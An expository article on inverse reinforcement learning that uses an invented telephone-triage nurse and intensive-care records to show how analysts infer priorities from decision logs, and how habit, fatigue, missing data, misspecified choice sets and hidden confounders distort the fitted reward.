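# Learning an operator's priorities from recorded decisions, and how habit, fatigue and institutional pressure distort the result

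## What recorded decisions can reveal about priorities

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a set of statistical methods for inferring what a person, here called the operator, was trying to achieve from a log of their decisions. The log records the situations the operator met and the action they chose in each. From it, an analyst estimates a reward function, a formula that scores each action in each situation, and treats it as a stand-in for the operator's priorities. These priorities are the relative weights the operator gives to the outcomes at stake, such as a missed emergency and a wasted appointment, apart from the influence of habit, tiredness and outside pressure.

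In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward, and a program learns by trial and error to act in a way that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with the behaviour and tries to infer the reward.

Many services already keep suitable logs for their own purposes. Telephone triage lines record what each caller reported and what the nurse advised, ambulance dispatchers record which crew went where, clinicians record treatments, and network security teams record which alerts they escalated or closed. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models of expert decision* (2026) points out that analysts usually have the final decisions but not the rationale behind them, and that asking the decision-makers does not fully solve the problem, because people often cannot say precisely which factors they used.

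People use recorded decisions to learn an operator's priorities for several purposes, including decision support and automation. As an example of decision support, Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on that function improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning. As an early example of automation, Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how researchers estimated an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight and used them to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced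 manoeuvres.

Recorded decisions can also be used for audit, where the aim is to learn the weights themselves, meaning how much each priority counts in the operator's decisions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) gives the example of a health economist who wants to quantify how physicians trade off risk and benefit from their observed treatment decisions. The manager of a triage line might want to know the same about the nurses.

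Audit is the hardest of these uses to satisfy, and a method's success at the others is weak evidence that it will work for audit. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm performs close to the expert's level, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. This guarantee is very useful for training a system to fly a helicopter, but much less useful to an auditor who wants to know what the pilot cared about.

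### Where the idea came from

The idea that choices are evidence of preferences predates machine learning. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938 to study consumer choice. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) explains that if a consumer chose one bundle of goods when she could have bought another, she revealed that she prefers the one she chose. Under Samuelson's weak axiom, her choices are consistent only if she never reveals the opposite preference on another occasion. Samuelson assumed that the economist could observe everything the consumer would buy at every price. In 1967 Afriat considered the more realistic case of a finite list of purchases. He proved that the list passes a slightly relaxed consistency test exactly when some utility function (a formula that scores outcomes) could have produced every purchase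 on it.

A triage log would soon violate Samuelson's weak axiom, which requires consistent choices between the same options. A nurse might refer one high-risk caller and then advise self-care to another whose log entry is identical. She may have wavered, or she may have heard something in the second call that nobody recorded. Economists dealt with such inconsistencies by treating choice as probabilistic. In the random utility models that Daniel McFadden set out in 1973, the value of each option is a score plus a random shock that the person choosing knows but the researcher does not.

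John Rust extended that model to decisions that change what comes next in a 1987 study of when a maintenance manager replaced bus engines. Running an old engine for another month saves the price of a new one but raises the risk of a breakdown, so the manager has to think ahead. Rust assumed that he did, and used the replacement record to estimate the costs the manager was weighing. Economists call the resulting family of methods dynamic discrete choice. Rust's study is a close precedent for studying operators because its data were one man's decisions at work.

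Computer scientists reached the same problem through robotics. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) derived three algorithms for acquiring skilled behaviour from an expert and for finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. They also identified that many different rewards fit the same behaviour, which has remained a difficulty for the field.

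For some years the two fields worked on the same problem in different terms. Kang proves that Rust's model and the "maximum entropy" form of IRL that Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed between 2008 and 2010 give identical choice probabilities once the analyst matches a few scaling conventions. An analyst with a triage log can therefore use methods from both fields.

### The model of a decision

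A situation is what the operator faces when making a choice, and an action is one of the options open to them. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It describes only behaviour. For example, "refers four in five high-risk callers" is part of a policy.

The analyst treats the work as a Markov decision process, which has a set of situations *S*, a set of actions *A*, probabilities *p*(*s′*|*s*, *a*) of meeting situation *s′* after taking action *a* in situation *s*, a reward *r*(*s*, *a*), and a discount factor β between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. "Markov" means that the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken. A policy π(*a*|*s*) gives the probability of taking action *a* in situation *s*. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next situation: *Q*(*s*,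 *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + β·E[*V*(*s′*)], where *V* is the value of being in a situation. The log contains triples (*s*, *a*, *s′*) but not the rewards.

Something has to connect value to behaviour, and most analysts use the softmax choice rule. It is the assumption that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

π(*a*|*s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/σ) / Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *a′*)/σ), with the sum running over all the actions *a′* open to the operator.

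The number σ is the choice noise, which measures how loosely choices follow value. When σ is near zero, the operator almost always takes the best action, and when σ is very large, the operator chooses almost at random. With only two actions, the log-odds of choosing one over the other (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) equal the difference in their values divided by σ.

### An invented nurse

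Take a nurse on a telephone triage line. She is an invention and so are her numbers, which has the advantage that her true priorities are known. For each caller she either refers, which uses up an appointment, or advises self-care. One caller in five is high risk. Her log-odds of referring are

*a*·*x* − *b*,

where *x* is 1 for a high-risk caller and 0 for a low-risk one, *a* = 3 is the value she puts on referring a high-risk caller, and *b* = 1.5 is what an appointment costs in her eyes. Self-care scores zero, the choice noise is 1, and her advice to one caller has no effect on who rings next, so the value of an action is simply its reward. In a thousand calls she does roughly this:

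| Caller | Calls | Log-odds of referring | Share she refers | Referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 200 | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 81.8% | 164 |
| Low risk | 800 | 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 | 18.2% | 146 |

The priority to recover is the ratio *a*/*b* = 2, which means the nurse values getting a high-risk caller seen twice as much as saving an appointment. If she could judge only the probability that a caller was high risk, and weighed it in the same way, she would lean towards referring once that probability passed one half. A nurse with a ratio of 4 would lean that way once it passed one quarter.

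An analyst who knows the form of the model can recover the ratio from the two percentages. A referral rate of 18.2% among low-risk callers means log-odds of −1.5, so *b* is 1.5. A rate of 81.8% among high-risk callers means log-odds of 1.5, so adding *b* gives *a* = 3.

The analysis aims to estimate the ratio of *a* to *b* rather than their separate values, because choice noise scales both by the same factor. Suppose a colleague has exactly the same priorities as the first nurse but half the noise. She refers 95.3% of high-risk callers and 4.7% of low-risk ones. An analyst who assumed her noise was 1 would estimate *a* = 6 and *b* = 3, but the ratio would still be 2.

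The first nurse referred 146 low-risk callers and did not refer 36 high-risk ones, and researchers explain such choices in three ways. Economists assume that she knew something about those callers that the log omits, and that every choice was right by her own standards. Ramachandran and Amir, who introduced a Bayesian version of IRL in 2007, treated such choices as errors. Maximum entropy IRL attributes them to a taste for varying her actions, which the economists Rawat and Rust find hard to motivate. In an example this simple, all three accounts predict the same percentages. Kang makes the more general point that observations of situations and actions cannot distinguish the economists' model from the maximum entropy one. The interpretation still matters, because a decision aid should discourage the 146 referrals if they were slips, but not if they reflect something the nurse heard in the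 caller's breathing.

### Copying decisions and learning what they were for

Somebody who only wants software that behaves like the nurse doesn't need to infer the reward. Imitation learning copies the policy directly, as an ordinary problem of predicting the action from the situation. This nurse's whole policy is the two percentages, so imitation learning only has to reproduce those.

Copying decisions requires fewer assumptions than inferring a reward. Rawat and Rust note that an analyst can learn a decision rule from enough pairs of situations and actions without assuming that the actions were optimal, or even sensible. A reward is also not always more compact than a decision rule. Ng and Russell argued that it often is, which is plausible for a helicopter, but in the triage example the rule consists of two percentages and the reward of two weights.

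The argument for inferring the nurse's reward, rather than copying her policy, is that the reward can still predict her choices when circumstances change. Suppose the service opens evening clinics, and each appointment now delays other callers half as much. If the nurse's priorities stay the same, the *b* in her log-odds falls to 0.75, and she would refer 90.5% of high-risk callers and 32.1% of low-risk ones. A copy of her old policy would still refer 81.8% and 18.2%, because it doesn't represent the delay to other callers. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, go further and hold that even slight changes in the environment are likely to make a copied policy unusable. That seems too strong for work like triage, where a copy fails when the consequences of an action change. If the share of high-risk callers doubled to 40%, the copy would still match the nurse, since she responds to each caller's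 risk and not to the mix of callers.

Fu and colleagues (2018), whose experiment Rawat and Rust report, used two methods to train a simulated four-legged robot, or "ant", to walk, and then disabled two of its legs. The ant trained by an imitation method called GAIL failed completely. With a reward designed to carry over to new conditions, the ant could learn to crawl instead. Economists value estimates of preferences that carry over in the same way, because they can use them to forecast the effects of new policies. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past behaviour alone could not show what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated Danish consumers' preferences under the high tax and then computed what those consumers would do under other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined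 with a higher one on petrol could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

Forecasts of this kind depend on having the right reward, and a good fit to the log does not guarantee that. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. An analyst could predict this person's behaviour almost perfectly and still be wrong about what the person values. A model that only copied the smoker would reproduce the smoking accurately, but a reward fitted to the log in the usual way would put a high value on cigarettes, and a decision aid built on that reward would recommend them.

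### How habit, fatigue and institutional pressure reach the choice

Like smokers, operators sometimes act for reasons that have little to do with the outcomes at stake. Three common reasons at work are habit, fatigue and institutional pressure. Habit is a tendency to repeat an earlier action whatever its present value. For example, the nurse may refer a sixth caller because she referred the last five. Fatigue is a change in how a person decides, caused by how long or how hard they have worked. It may make the nurse's choices more erratic or bias her towards whichever answer ends the call sooner. Institutional pressure covers the rules, targets, liability and supervision that discourage some actions or make them unavailable. If a manager counts referrals and questions anyone who makes too many, the nurse has a reason to avoid referring callers besides saving appointments.

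A causal diagram makes the trouble plain. In words, with each arrow meaning "influences":

- caller's risk → value of each action → choice
- nurse's priorities → value of each action → choice
- her earlier choices → choice (habit)
- hours and calls worked → choice (fatigue)
- rules, targets, liability, supervision → choice (institutional pressure)

Here "value" means value by the nurse's own priorities. Habit, fatigue and institutional pressure each have an arrow that leads to the choice without passing through value. An analyst who uses the plain softmax model includes only the top two lines, so these influences distort the estimates of *a* and *b*. When the manager counts referrals, the nurse appears more reluctant to use an appointment and the fitted ratio falls, though she cares about high-risk callers exactly as much as before. An influence is a confounder if it shifts choices in this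 way and the analyst, having left it out of the model, mistakes it for a priority.

Noise in the softmax rule scatters choices around their values, and an analyst can average it out over many calls. Evans and colleagues stress that people also depart from their best choices systematically, and that an analyst who models these departures as random error risks mistaking them for preferences. A target that discourages referrals, for example, biases every call in the same direction, so ten times as much data would give the analyst the same wrong ratio with a narrower margin of error.

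Fatigue changes during a shift, and decisions can change with it. A nurse who decides one way at nine in the morning and another way at five in the afternoon does not have a single policy to infer the nurse's priorities from. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* observes that earlier attempts to model people's imperfections, including one by Evans and colleagues, assumed that the person's policy was fixed over time.

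The line between pressure and priorities is partly a matter of definition. If the nurse refers more callers because she fears a lawsuit, an economist in Samuelson's tradition could say that avoiding lawsuits is one of the things she wants. That view is sensible for predicting what she will do next month under the same management, and the fear then belongs in the reward. A decision aid should leave the fear out, because otherwise the software would keep steering callers into appointments to protect a nurse who is no longer making the decision. Calling some weights her "true" priorities, or any of her choices a mistake, therefore requires a standard from outside the log.

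## Preparing the log: what the operator saw and could do

The invented nurse's log was easy to analyse because each call was one decision, the nurse had two options, and the one fact that mattered about a caller had its own column. Real logs come from booking systems, bedside monitors and billing software, and the analyst has to give them this structure before fitting anything. Mistakes at this stage can seriously distort the result. In the triage example, one ordinary mistake raises the fitted ratio from 2 to 2.4, and another lowers it from 2 to 1.25.

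### What counts as one decision

Treatment in intensive care is continuous, so the analyst has to divide it into steps, whereas a triage call has a beginning and an end and can reasonably be treated as one decision. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how clinicians treat dangerously low blood pressure. They divided 1,684 intensive-care stays into about 100,000 hourly steps, or roughly 60 per stay, each with one of four actions: no treatment, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), a dose of intravenous fluid, or both.

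An hour of "no treatment" may mean that a doctor examined the patient and decided to wait, or that nobody reviewed the patient at all. The softmax model treats both as choices. Suppose a doctor reviews each patient every four hours and leaves the treatment unchanged in between. The hourly log then has four entries for every decision, and an analyst who treats them as independent will report margins of error about half as wide as they should be. The doctor will also seem to repeat her last action out of habit. If the time steps are too long, a doctor may start and stop a drug within one step. The analyst then sees a single action and misses the change in the patient that made her stop.

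Long runs of one action that end at regular times, such as ward rounds, suggest that the steps are too short. The analyst can also refit the model with steps of two and four hours, adjusting the discount factor to match. The doctor's priorities don't depend on the step length the analyst chooses, so a large change in the estimates means something is wrong with the steps.

### What the operator knew

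The model's description of a situation should contain what the operator knew when she chose. Some fields are filled in later, such as a final diagnosis or a code the nurse types after the call to justify a referral. An analyst who includes them may mistake a sensible decision for a careless one. Time stamps usually reveal this problem. Information that the operator had but the log lacks is much harder to notice.

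In an example from Benac and colleagues, Treatment A is best for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure, and Treatment B is best for the rest, who have high blood pressure. The doctors always choose correctly, but the dataset omits blood pressure. An analyst using standard IRL would conclude that Treatment B has the higher reward and that 25% of the decisions were errors. It is just as plausible that the doctors chose well using a reading missing from the dataset, and the analyst cannot tell from the data which explanation is right. Benac and colleagues say the answer depends on whether the analyst trusts the data collection or the doctors more, and they choose to trust the doctors.

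Something similar could easily happen on the triage line. Suppose the log's risk flag comes from a questionnaire that misses half of the high-risk callers, while the nurse recognises all of them by ear. Her behaviour is the same as before, but the log now looks like this:

| Flag in the log | Calls | Referrals | Share she refers | Log-odds of referring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 100 | 82 | 81.8% | 1.50 |
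| Low risk | 900 | 228 | 25.3% | −1.08 |

The analyst would estimate *b* = 1.08 and *a* = 2.58, a ratio of 2.4 instead of 2. The nurse would appear more willing to use up appointments than she is, because the analyst would count 82 of her referrals of high-risk callers as referrals of low-risk callers.

These percentages can't reveal the problem, because the softmax rule can fit any pair of them, but follow-up records might. Of the 228 callers she referred despite a low-risk flag, 82 (36%) were in fact high risk, compared with 18 of the 672 (3%) she advised to care for themselves. If the first group later turns out to be much sicker than the second, she was probably responding to something outside the log. The comparison could mislead, though, because an appointment can itself change what happens to a caller, and the service may never hear again from people it advised to stay at home.

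### Estimating how much is missing

Benac and colleagues developed a method, minimum-perturbation IRL, that estimates how much information would have to be missing for the operators' actions to look optimal. It doesn't recover the missing information. The method works on episodes, which are linked series of decisions such as one patient's stay, and it has three steps:

1. Fit one reward function to all the episodes, using only the recorded variables and the softmax rule. This is ordinary IRL.
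2. Freeze that reward function.
3. Give each episode its own adjustment to the reward, and search for the smallest adjustments that make the recorded actions look close to optimal.

The reward in episode *n* is then

*r*ₙ(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + Σₖ κ(*s*, μₖ)·*z*ₙ(*k*, *a*),

where *r* is the frozen reward and the μₖ are reference points spread among the recorded situations. The weight κ equals 1 at a reference point and falls towards 0 with distance from it. The number *z*ₙ(*k*, *a*) is a bonus or penalty for action *a* near point *k*, in that episode only. To measure the missing information, Benac and colleagues add up the absolute values of these numbers for each episode and take the average over episodes.

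Freezing the shared reward means the adjustments explain only what the recorded variables could not. The weights are fixed because otherwise the model could multiply *z* by a larger factor and make *z* arbitrarily small without changing the predicted behaviour, which would make the total meaningless. Each adjustment counts once per episode, so a hidden fact that affects ten decisions about a patient isn't counted ten times.

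Benac and colleagues first tested the method on simulated navigation, where they knew what information was missing. An agent moved to the centre of a square and then turned left or right according to a signal that the researchers left out of the data. Ordinary IRL predicted almost every action outside the centre but only 67.9% of those inside it. The adjustments raised that figure to 99.6% and were concentrated in the centre, where the signal mattered. When the researchers added a second turn controlled by the same signal, the average adjustment hardly changed (1.1, compared with 1.2 for one turn). When a separate signal controlled the second turn, the average rose to 2.7. The adjustment therefore increased with the amount of hidden information, not with the number of decisions it affected.

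They also hid variables from a simulator of monthly chemotherapy decisions and from the intensive-care records:

| Data | Variables the analyst could use | Actions matched by ordinary IRL | Actions matched with adjustments | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer simulator | All but one weak predictor | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator | Time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
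| Cancer simulator | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The last two rows are good evidence for the measure. Variables that barely predict treatment hardly changed it, while the full set cut it by more than half.

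The 90% match in intensive care doesn't show that the clinicians knew something the records lack. With 30 reference points and four actions, the model had 120 adjustable numbers to explain about 60 decisions in each stay, and the method fitted those numbers to the same decisions. A penalty pushes most of the numbers towards zero, but the model may still have enough freedom to match the decisions closely even if the clinicians had no extra information.

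The assumption that the operators chose well is a bigger problem for learning priorities. Anything that makes their choices inconsistent will end up in the adjustments. A doctor who treats less aggressively at the end of a night shift would look as if she had noticed something reassuring about her patients. If two doctors had different priorities, their decisions would look like those of one doctor treating two kinds of patient. The average adjustment is best read as the amount of missing information it would take to justify every decision in the log. When it is large, Benac and colleagues recommend better data collection or more caution in later analysis, which seems right whatever the cause.

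The method also needs episodes with several decisions. If each triage call were its own episode, the method could explain any choice with a separate adjustment, and the total would be little more than a count of the 182 calls in which the nurse took the less likely action.

### Grouping continuous records

Many methods estimate how often each action follows each situation, so they need situations that recur. Analysts create them by sorting continuous readings into groups. The intensive-care data have 14 clinical measurements, and splitting each one into low, normal and high would create about 4.8 million groups. With 100,000 hourly records, most of those groups would be empty.

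Broad groups have enough records but merge situations that the operator treats differently, which has the same effect as a missing observation. If the analyst set the cut-off for "high risk" so high that half of the nurse's high-risk callers fell below it, he would get the same wrong ratio of 2.4. Broad groups can also break the Markov assumption, because they leave out facts that affect what happens next. A patient with low and falling blood pressure has different prospects from one with low and rising pressure, even though both are in the "low" group.

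The analyst can check for this by testing whether the original reading still predicts the action inside a group. If doctors give vasopressors mostly to the patients at the bottom of the "low" group, that group needs splitting. Benac and colleagues avoid groups by feeding the measurements to a neural network, after rescaling them so that those with large numerical ranges don't dominate. This removes the arbitrary cut-offs but not the need for data, and they acknowledge that their adjustments may be hard to learn when there are many variables.

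### Which actions were open

The softmax rule requires the analyst to specify the choice set, meaning the actions open to the operator at that moment. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper pack in dull packaging that contains more. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

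Suppose the triage line has no appointments left for a quarter of calls, regardless of the caller's risk, and the log records those calls as self-care. The nurse's referral rates fall to 61.3% for high-risk callers and 13.7% for low-risk ones. An analyst who assumes that she could always refer will estimate *a* = 2.30 and *b* = 1.84, a ratio of 1.25. She then seems to care little more about getting a high-risk caller seen than about saving an appointment, because the analyst has treated calls with no appointments available as her choices. If the log shows how many appointments were left, the analyst can drop the calls in which the nurse had no choice, and the ratio returns to 2.

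Mistakes of this kind can sometimes be detected in the log. The nurse normally refers 82% of high-risk callers, so the chance that she would choose not to refer five in a row is about 1 in 5,000. A run like that suggests that referral was unavailable to her. The opposite mistake, leaving out an action that was available, is easy to detect if the operator ever takes that action, as Freedman and colleagues point out.

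They also tested which mistakes do the most harm. In four grid worlds containing lava, a simulated person demonstrated the best route available to her, and a robot inferred her reward while assuming the wrong set of available routes. They measured how much performance the robot lost compared with one that knew the right set. When the best route was open to the person, the average loss was close to zero, whichever other routes the robot wrongly added or left out. When the robot wrongly assumed that the best route was open to her, the average loss was 0.23 if its assumed set included all her real options, and 2.06 if it left some out. The largest single loss was 24.7.

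The last combination is so harmful because the person's choice can be the worst route in the robot's assumed set. Suppose she can choose only between two bad routes and picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's set contains her route and several better ones, but not the route she rejected, it will infer that she wants to walk a long way through lava, when she was actually trying to avoid it.

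Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set when in doubt, which makes this combination less likely. The evidence for that advice is fairly thin. Each kind of mistake had only 24 trials, with choice sets drawn at random, and the median loss was zero for every kind, so a few very bad cases produced the high averages. Assuming too large a set can also cause errors. The analyst of the triage log assumed the larger set, and his ratio was still badly wrong. Recording which actions were open and which a rule had removed is better than guessing.

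### Hidden common causes

An unrecorded fact that influences both the operator's action and the outcome can also mislead the analyst about what the action achieves. Researchers in causal inference call such a fact an unobserved confounder. We call it a "hidden common cause" here because the previous section used "confounder" in a broader sense.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) illustrates the problem with drone footage of a motorway. A driver watches the tail lights of the car in front, slowing down when it brakes and accelerating when it doesn't, and he always gets this right. The car in front brakes half the time, but the footage doesn't show its lights. In the data, both accelerating and slowing down always turned out well. An analyst who uses IRL and estimates the effect of each action from these data will conclude that any way of driving,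 including constant acceleration, is as good as the driver's. In fact, constant acceleration would be right only half the time. Copying the driver also fails, because without the lights the copy would accelerate at random in half of all cases.

The nurse's log could mislead in the same way. If she refers callers who sound breathless, and breathless callers are more likely to end up in hospital, the callers she refers will do worse than others with the same risk flag. An analyst who took this at face value would think appointments harm people and that she refers callers anyway.

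*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) shows when copying an expert can still work despite hidden causes. The analyst draws a causal diagram, deletes the arrows that lead out of the action, and looks for a set of recorded variables that, when held fixed, leaves no connection between the action and the outcome. If such a set exists, a policy that copies how the expert's actions depend on those variables will perform as well as the expert. If not, the diagram cannot guarantee a successful copy, although Zhang and colleagues show that the particular numbers in the data sometimes can. The motorway example fails this test because the tail lights affect both the driver's action and its result. If they affected only his action, the recorded speeds and positions would be enough.

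*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the condition to several decisions in a row and proves that a copy can't be guaranteed without it. Bareinboim and colleagues explain that a later action can sometimes make an earlier mistake harmless, so a sequence may pass even though one of its decisions would fail alone. They also adapt the idea to IRL by having the analyst find the smallest set of variables that passes the test and consider only policies based on those variables, because he can correctly work out the consequences of those policies from the data. This adaptation doesn't help with the motorway example, because no set of recorded variables passes there and the only solution is to record the tail lights.

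Like Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, the test concerns how well a copied policy performs, not whether the operator's priorities can be recovered. Suppose the nurse's tiredness is missing from the log and affects the caller only through the option she picks. The log passes, and a copy of her policy would get the same results as she does, including the results of her tired decisions. But a reward fitted to the same log would still mix her tiredness with her priorities.

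#### Causes the expert sees and causes nobody sees

Causes missing from the dataset need different treatment depending on whether the expert knew about them. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives the example of airline ticket prices, where the dataset omits holidays, local events and fluctuating operating costs. All of these affect the final price, but the experts don't know the operating costs when they set the profit margin. A good imitation of the experts should respond to the holidays and events, because the experts do, and should ignore price changes caused by operating costs.

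Their algorithm, DML-IL, assumes that the recorded action is the expert's intended action plus random noise, and that this noise is unrelated to the noise a known number of steps earlier. The older part of the record therefore helps predict the present situation but is unrelated to the present noise. Economists call such a variable an instrument. The algorithm learns to generate plausible recent histories from the older record and fits the policy to these instead of the real ones. It can still use clues about holidays and events in the older record.

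In a simulation of ticket pricing, DML-IL came closest to the expert. Ordinary copying did little better than random pricing, and a method that used past records but ignored the noise did about as badly. DML-IL lost most of its advantage over the next-best method when the noise lasted 20 steps, because records that old contain little information about current demand. Shao and colleagues warn that the method doesn't suit every setting, and single out healthcare, where the effect of hidden causes on an action is rarely just additive. For the same reason, the method doesn't fit a nurse's choice between referral and self-care well.

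*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) extends causal imitation to long tasks with many variables. Checking the causal condition over a whole episode is impractical with a thousand steps, so the paper uses a sliding window of recent steps. This is valid if hidden influences fade within the window and the causal structure stays the same over time. In simulated mazes with hidden causes, the paper's two algorithms averaged 90% of the expert's success rate, while methods that ignored causal structure almost always failed. An earlier causal method that copies actions directly fell from 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze to 71% in a large one.

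One of their examples shows why an analyst shouldn't automatically use every available field. An ant-shaped robot walks through a maze in the wind, with a compass that the wind disturbs. The compass reading predicts the turns in the expert's demonstrations, but a copy that relies on it walks into walls when the wind changes, so the causal method leaves the reading out. These algorithms have practical limits for someone with only a log. They learn partly by trying out actions, which for a triage line would require a realistic simulator, and they need a causal diagram that somebody has to draw and defend.

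### Fields the log needs

No adjustment can fully replace a missing column, and some columns are difficult to reconstruct later. A log needs the following fields if an analyst is to separate priorities from habit, fatigue and institutional pressure:

- Time in shift, including when the operator started and took breaks. Without it, the analyst cannot tell tiredness from a change in the callers over the day.
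- The previous action and the exact order of cases, so that the analyst can check whether one choice makes the same choice more likely next time.
- The rules in force, with dates. These include targets, protocols and periods of closer supervision. When a rule changes on a known date, the analyst can compare the same operator before and after.
- Workload, such as the number of callers waiting and the calls handled in the past hour. A long queue can tire the nurse and also put pressure on her to finish calls quickly, so it needs its own column.
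- Who or what assigned the case. If each call goes to the next free nurse, nurses working at the same time should get similar callers. If a supervisor sends the difficult callers to the most experienced nurse, her referral rate partly reflects the supervisor's decisions.
- The actions open at that moment, including the number of appointments left.
- The information the operator had, with the time it reached her, and what later happened to the caller.

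## Fitting a reward to the decisions

Once the log is in order, the analyst can look for the reward function that best explains it. Most methods start from a list of features, measurable things that might matter to the operator, and score each action as a weighted sum of them. Fitting the reward then means finding the weights. In the triage example, the two features are whether the action gets a high-risk caller seen, which adds *a* to the score, and whether it uses up an appointment, which subtracts *b*.

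### The nurse's weights by hand

In 1,000 calls the nurse referred 164 of 200 high-risk callers and 146 of 800 low-risk ones. As in the first section, the log-odds of referral in each group give the weights:

- High risk: log(164/36) = 1.52 = *a* − *b*
- Low risk: log(146/654) = −1.50 = −*b*

So *b* is 1.50, *a* is 3.02 and their ratio is 2.01. The small error comes from rounding her referrals to whole callers. In a real log, the counts would also vary by chance, and the usual formula for that variation gives a 95% range of about 1.7 to 2.3 for the ratio. Narrowing the range to 0.1 either way would take about 7,000 calls.

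These weights are also the maximum likelihood estimates, meaning the ones that make the recorded choices most probable. If *p*₁ is the model's probability of referring a high-risk caller and *p*₀ its probability of referring a low-risk one, the logarithm of the likelihood is

164·log *p*₁ + 36·log(1 − *p*₁) + 146·log *p*₀ + 654·log(1 − *p*₀).

With more features there is usually no direct formula for the best weights, so the analyst improves them in small steps. The gradient gives the direction of steepest improvement, and for each feature it is the count observed in the log minus the count the model expects. If the model refers too few high-risk callers, *a* should rise, and if it uses too many appointments, *b* should rise.

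Suppose the analyst starts with both weights at zero and changes each by 0.005 times its gap:

| | *a* | *b* | High-risk callers referred | All callers referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 100 | 500 |
| After one step | 0.32 | 0.95 | 70 | 293 |
| After two steps | 0.79 | 0.86 | 96 | 334 |
| At the end | 3.02 | 1.50 | 164 | 310 |

After one step, the model uses roughly the right number of appointments but gives most of them to the wrong callers. The later steps correct this by raising *a*.

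### Maximum margin and feature matching

The earliest IRL algorithms treated the expert's behaviour as optimal, with no choice noise. Many rewards can make the same behaviour optimal, so Ng and Russell proposed choosing the one under which the expert's policy beats every alternative by the widest margin. Rawat and Rust describe a 2006 refinement by Ratliff and colleagues in which the margin grows as an alternative departs further from what the expert did.

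This approach doesn't suit the nurse, who refers some high-risk callers and not others. Her choices can all be optimal only if she is indifferent between the two actions, which means that *a* and *b* are both zero. The analyst could instead use only her usual actions, referring high-risk callers and advising self-care for the rest. Any weights with *a* > *b* > 0 make those actions optimal, so the ratio of *a* to *b* depends on the margin the analyst requires. If her usual policy must beat every alternative by the same total, the smallest weights that achieve this have a ratio of 5, because low-risk callers are four times as common and a small *b* is enough to make referring them all worse by that total. If the margin grows with the number of calls decided differently, the ratio is 2.

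The 2 is correct only by luck, because a nurse whose true ratio was 3 could have the same usual actions and would get the same two answers. How often an operator departs from her usual action is the best evidence of how strongly she prefers it, and margin methods discard that evidence. Ziebart and colleagues made the related objection in 2010 that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and that the features always miss something the expert cared about.

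Abbeel and Ng's method, introduced in the first section, matches the expert's feature counts. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's total reward under any given weights depends only on its feature counts. A policy that refers 164 high-risk callers and 310 callers in all therefore gets the same total reward as the nurse, whatever *a* and *b* are, so the method can copy an expert's performance without finding the expert's weights.

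However, a service could match both of the nurse's counts on average without behaving like her. For example, it could refer everyone on 18.25% of days, only high-risk callers on 63.75% of days and nobody on the remaining 18%.

### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues dealt with this by choosing the policy with the greatest entropy among all those that match the counts. Entropy measures how unpredictable the choices are, and for one situation it equals −Σ π(*a*|*s*)·log π(*a*|*s*). Following an idea from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, this method assumes no pattern in the behaviour beyond what the data require. Suppose the log also gives callers' ages, but age isn't one of the features. Policies that favour older or younger callers could match the counts equally well, but the maximum entropy policy treats both groups alike.

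Solving this problem gives the softmax choice rule, and the weights are the multipliers that enforce the match on each count. Rawat and Rust point out that the result is the same as maximum likelihood under that rule. The steps in the nurse's table are therefore maximum entropy IRL in its simplest form. The method can handle inconsistent behaviour because the counts include the 36 high-risk callers she didn't refer.

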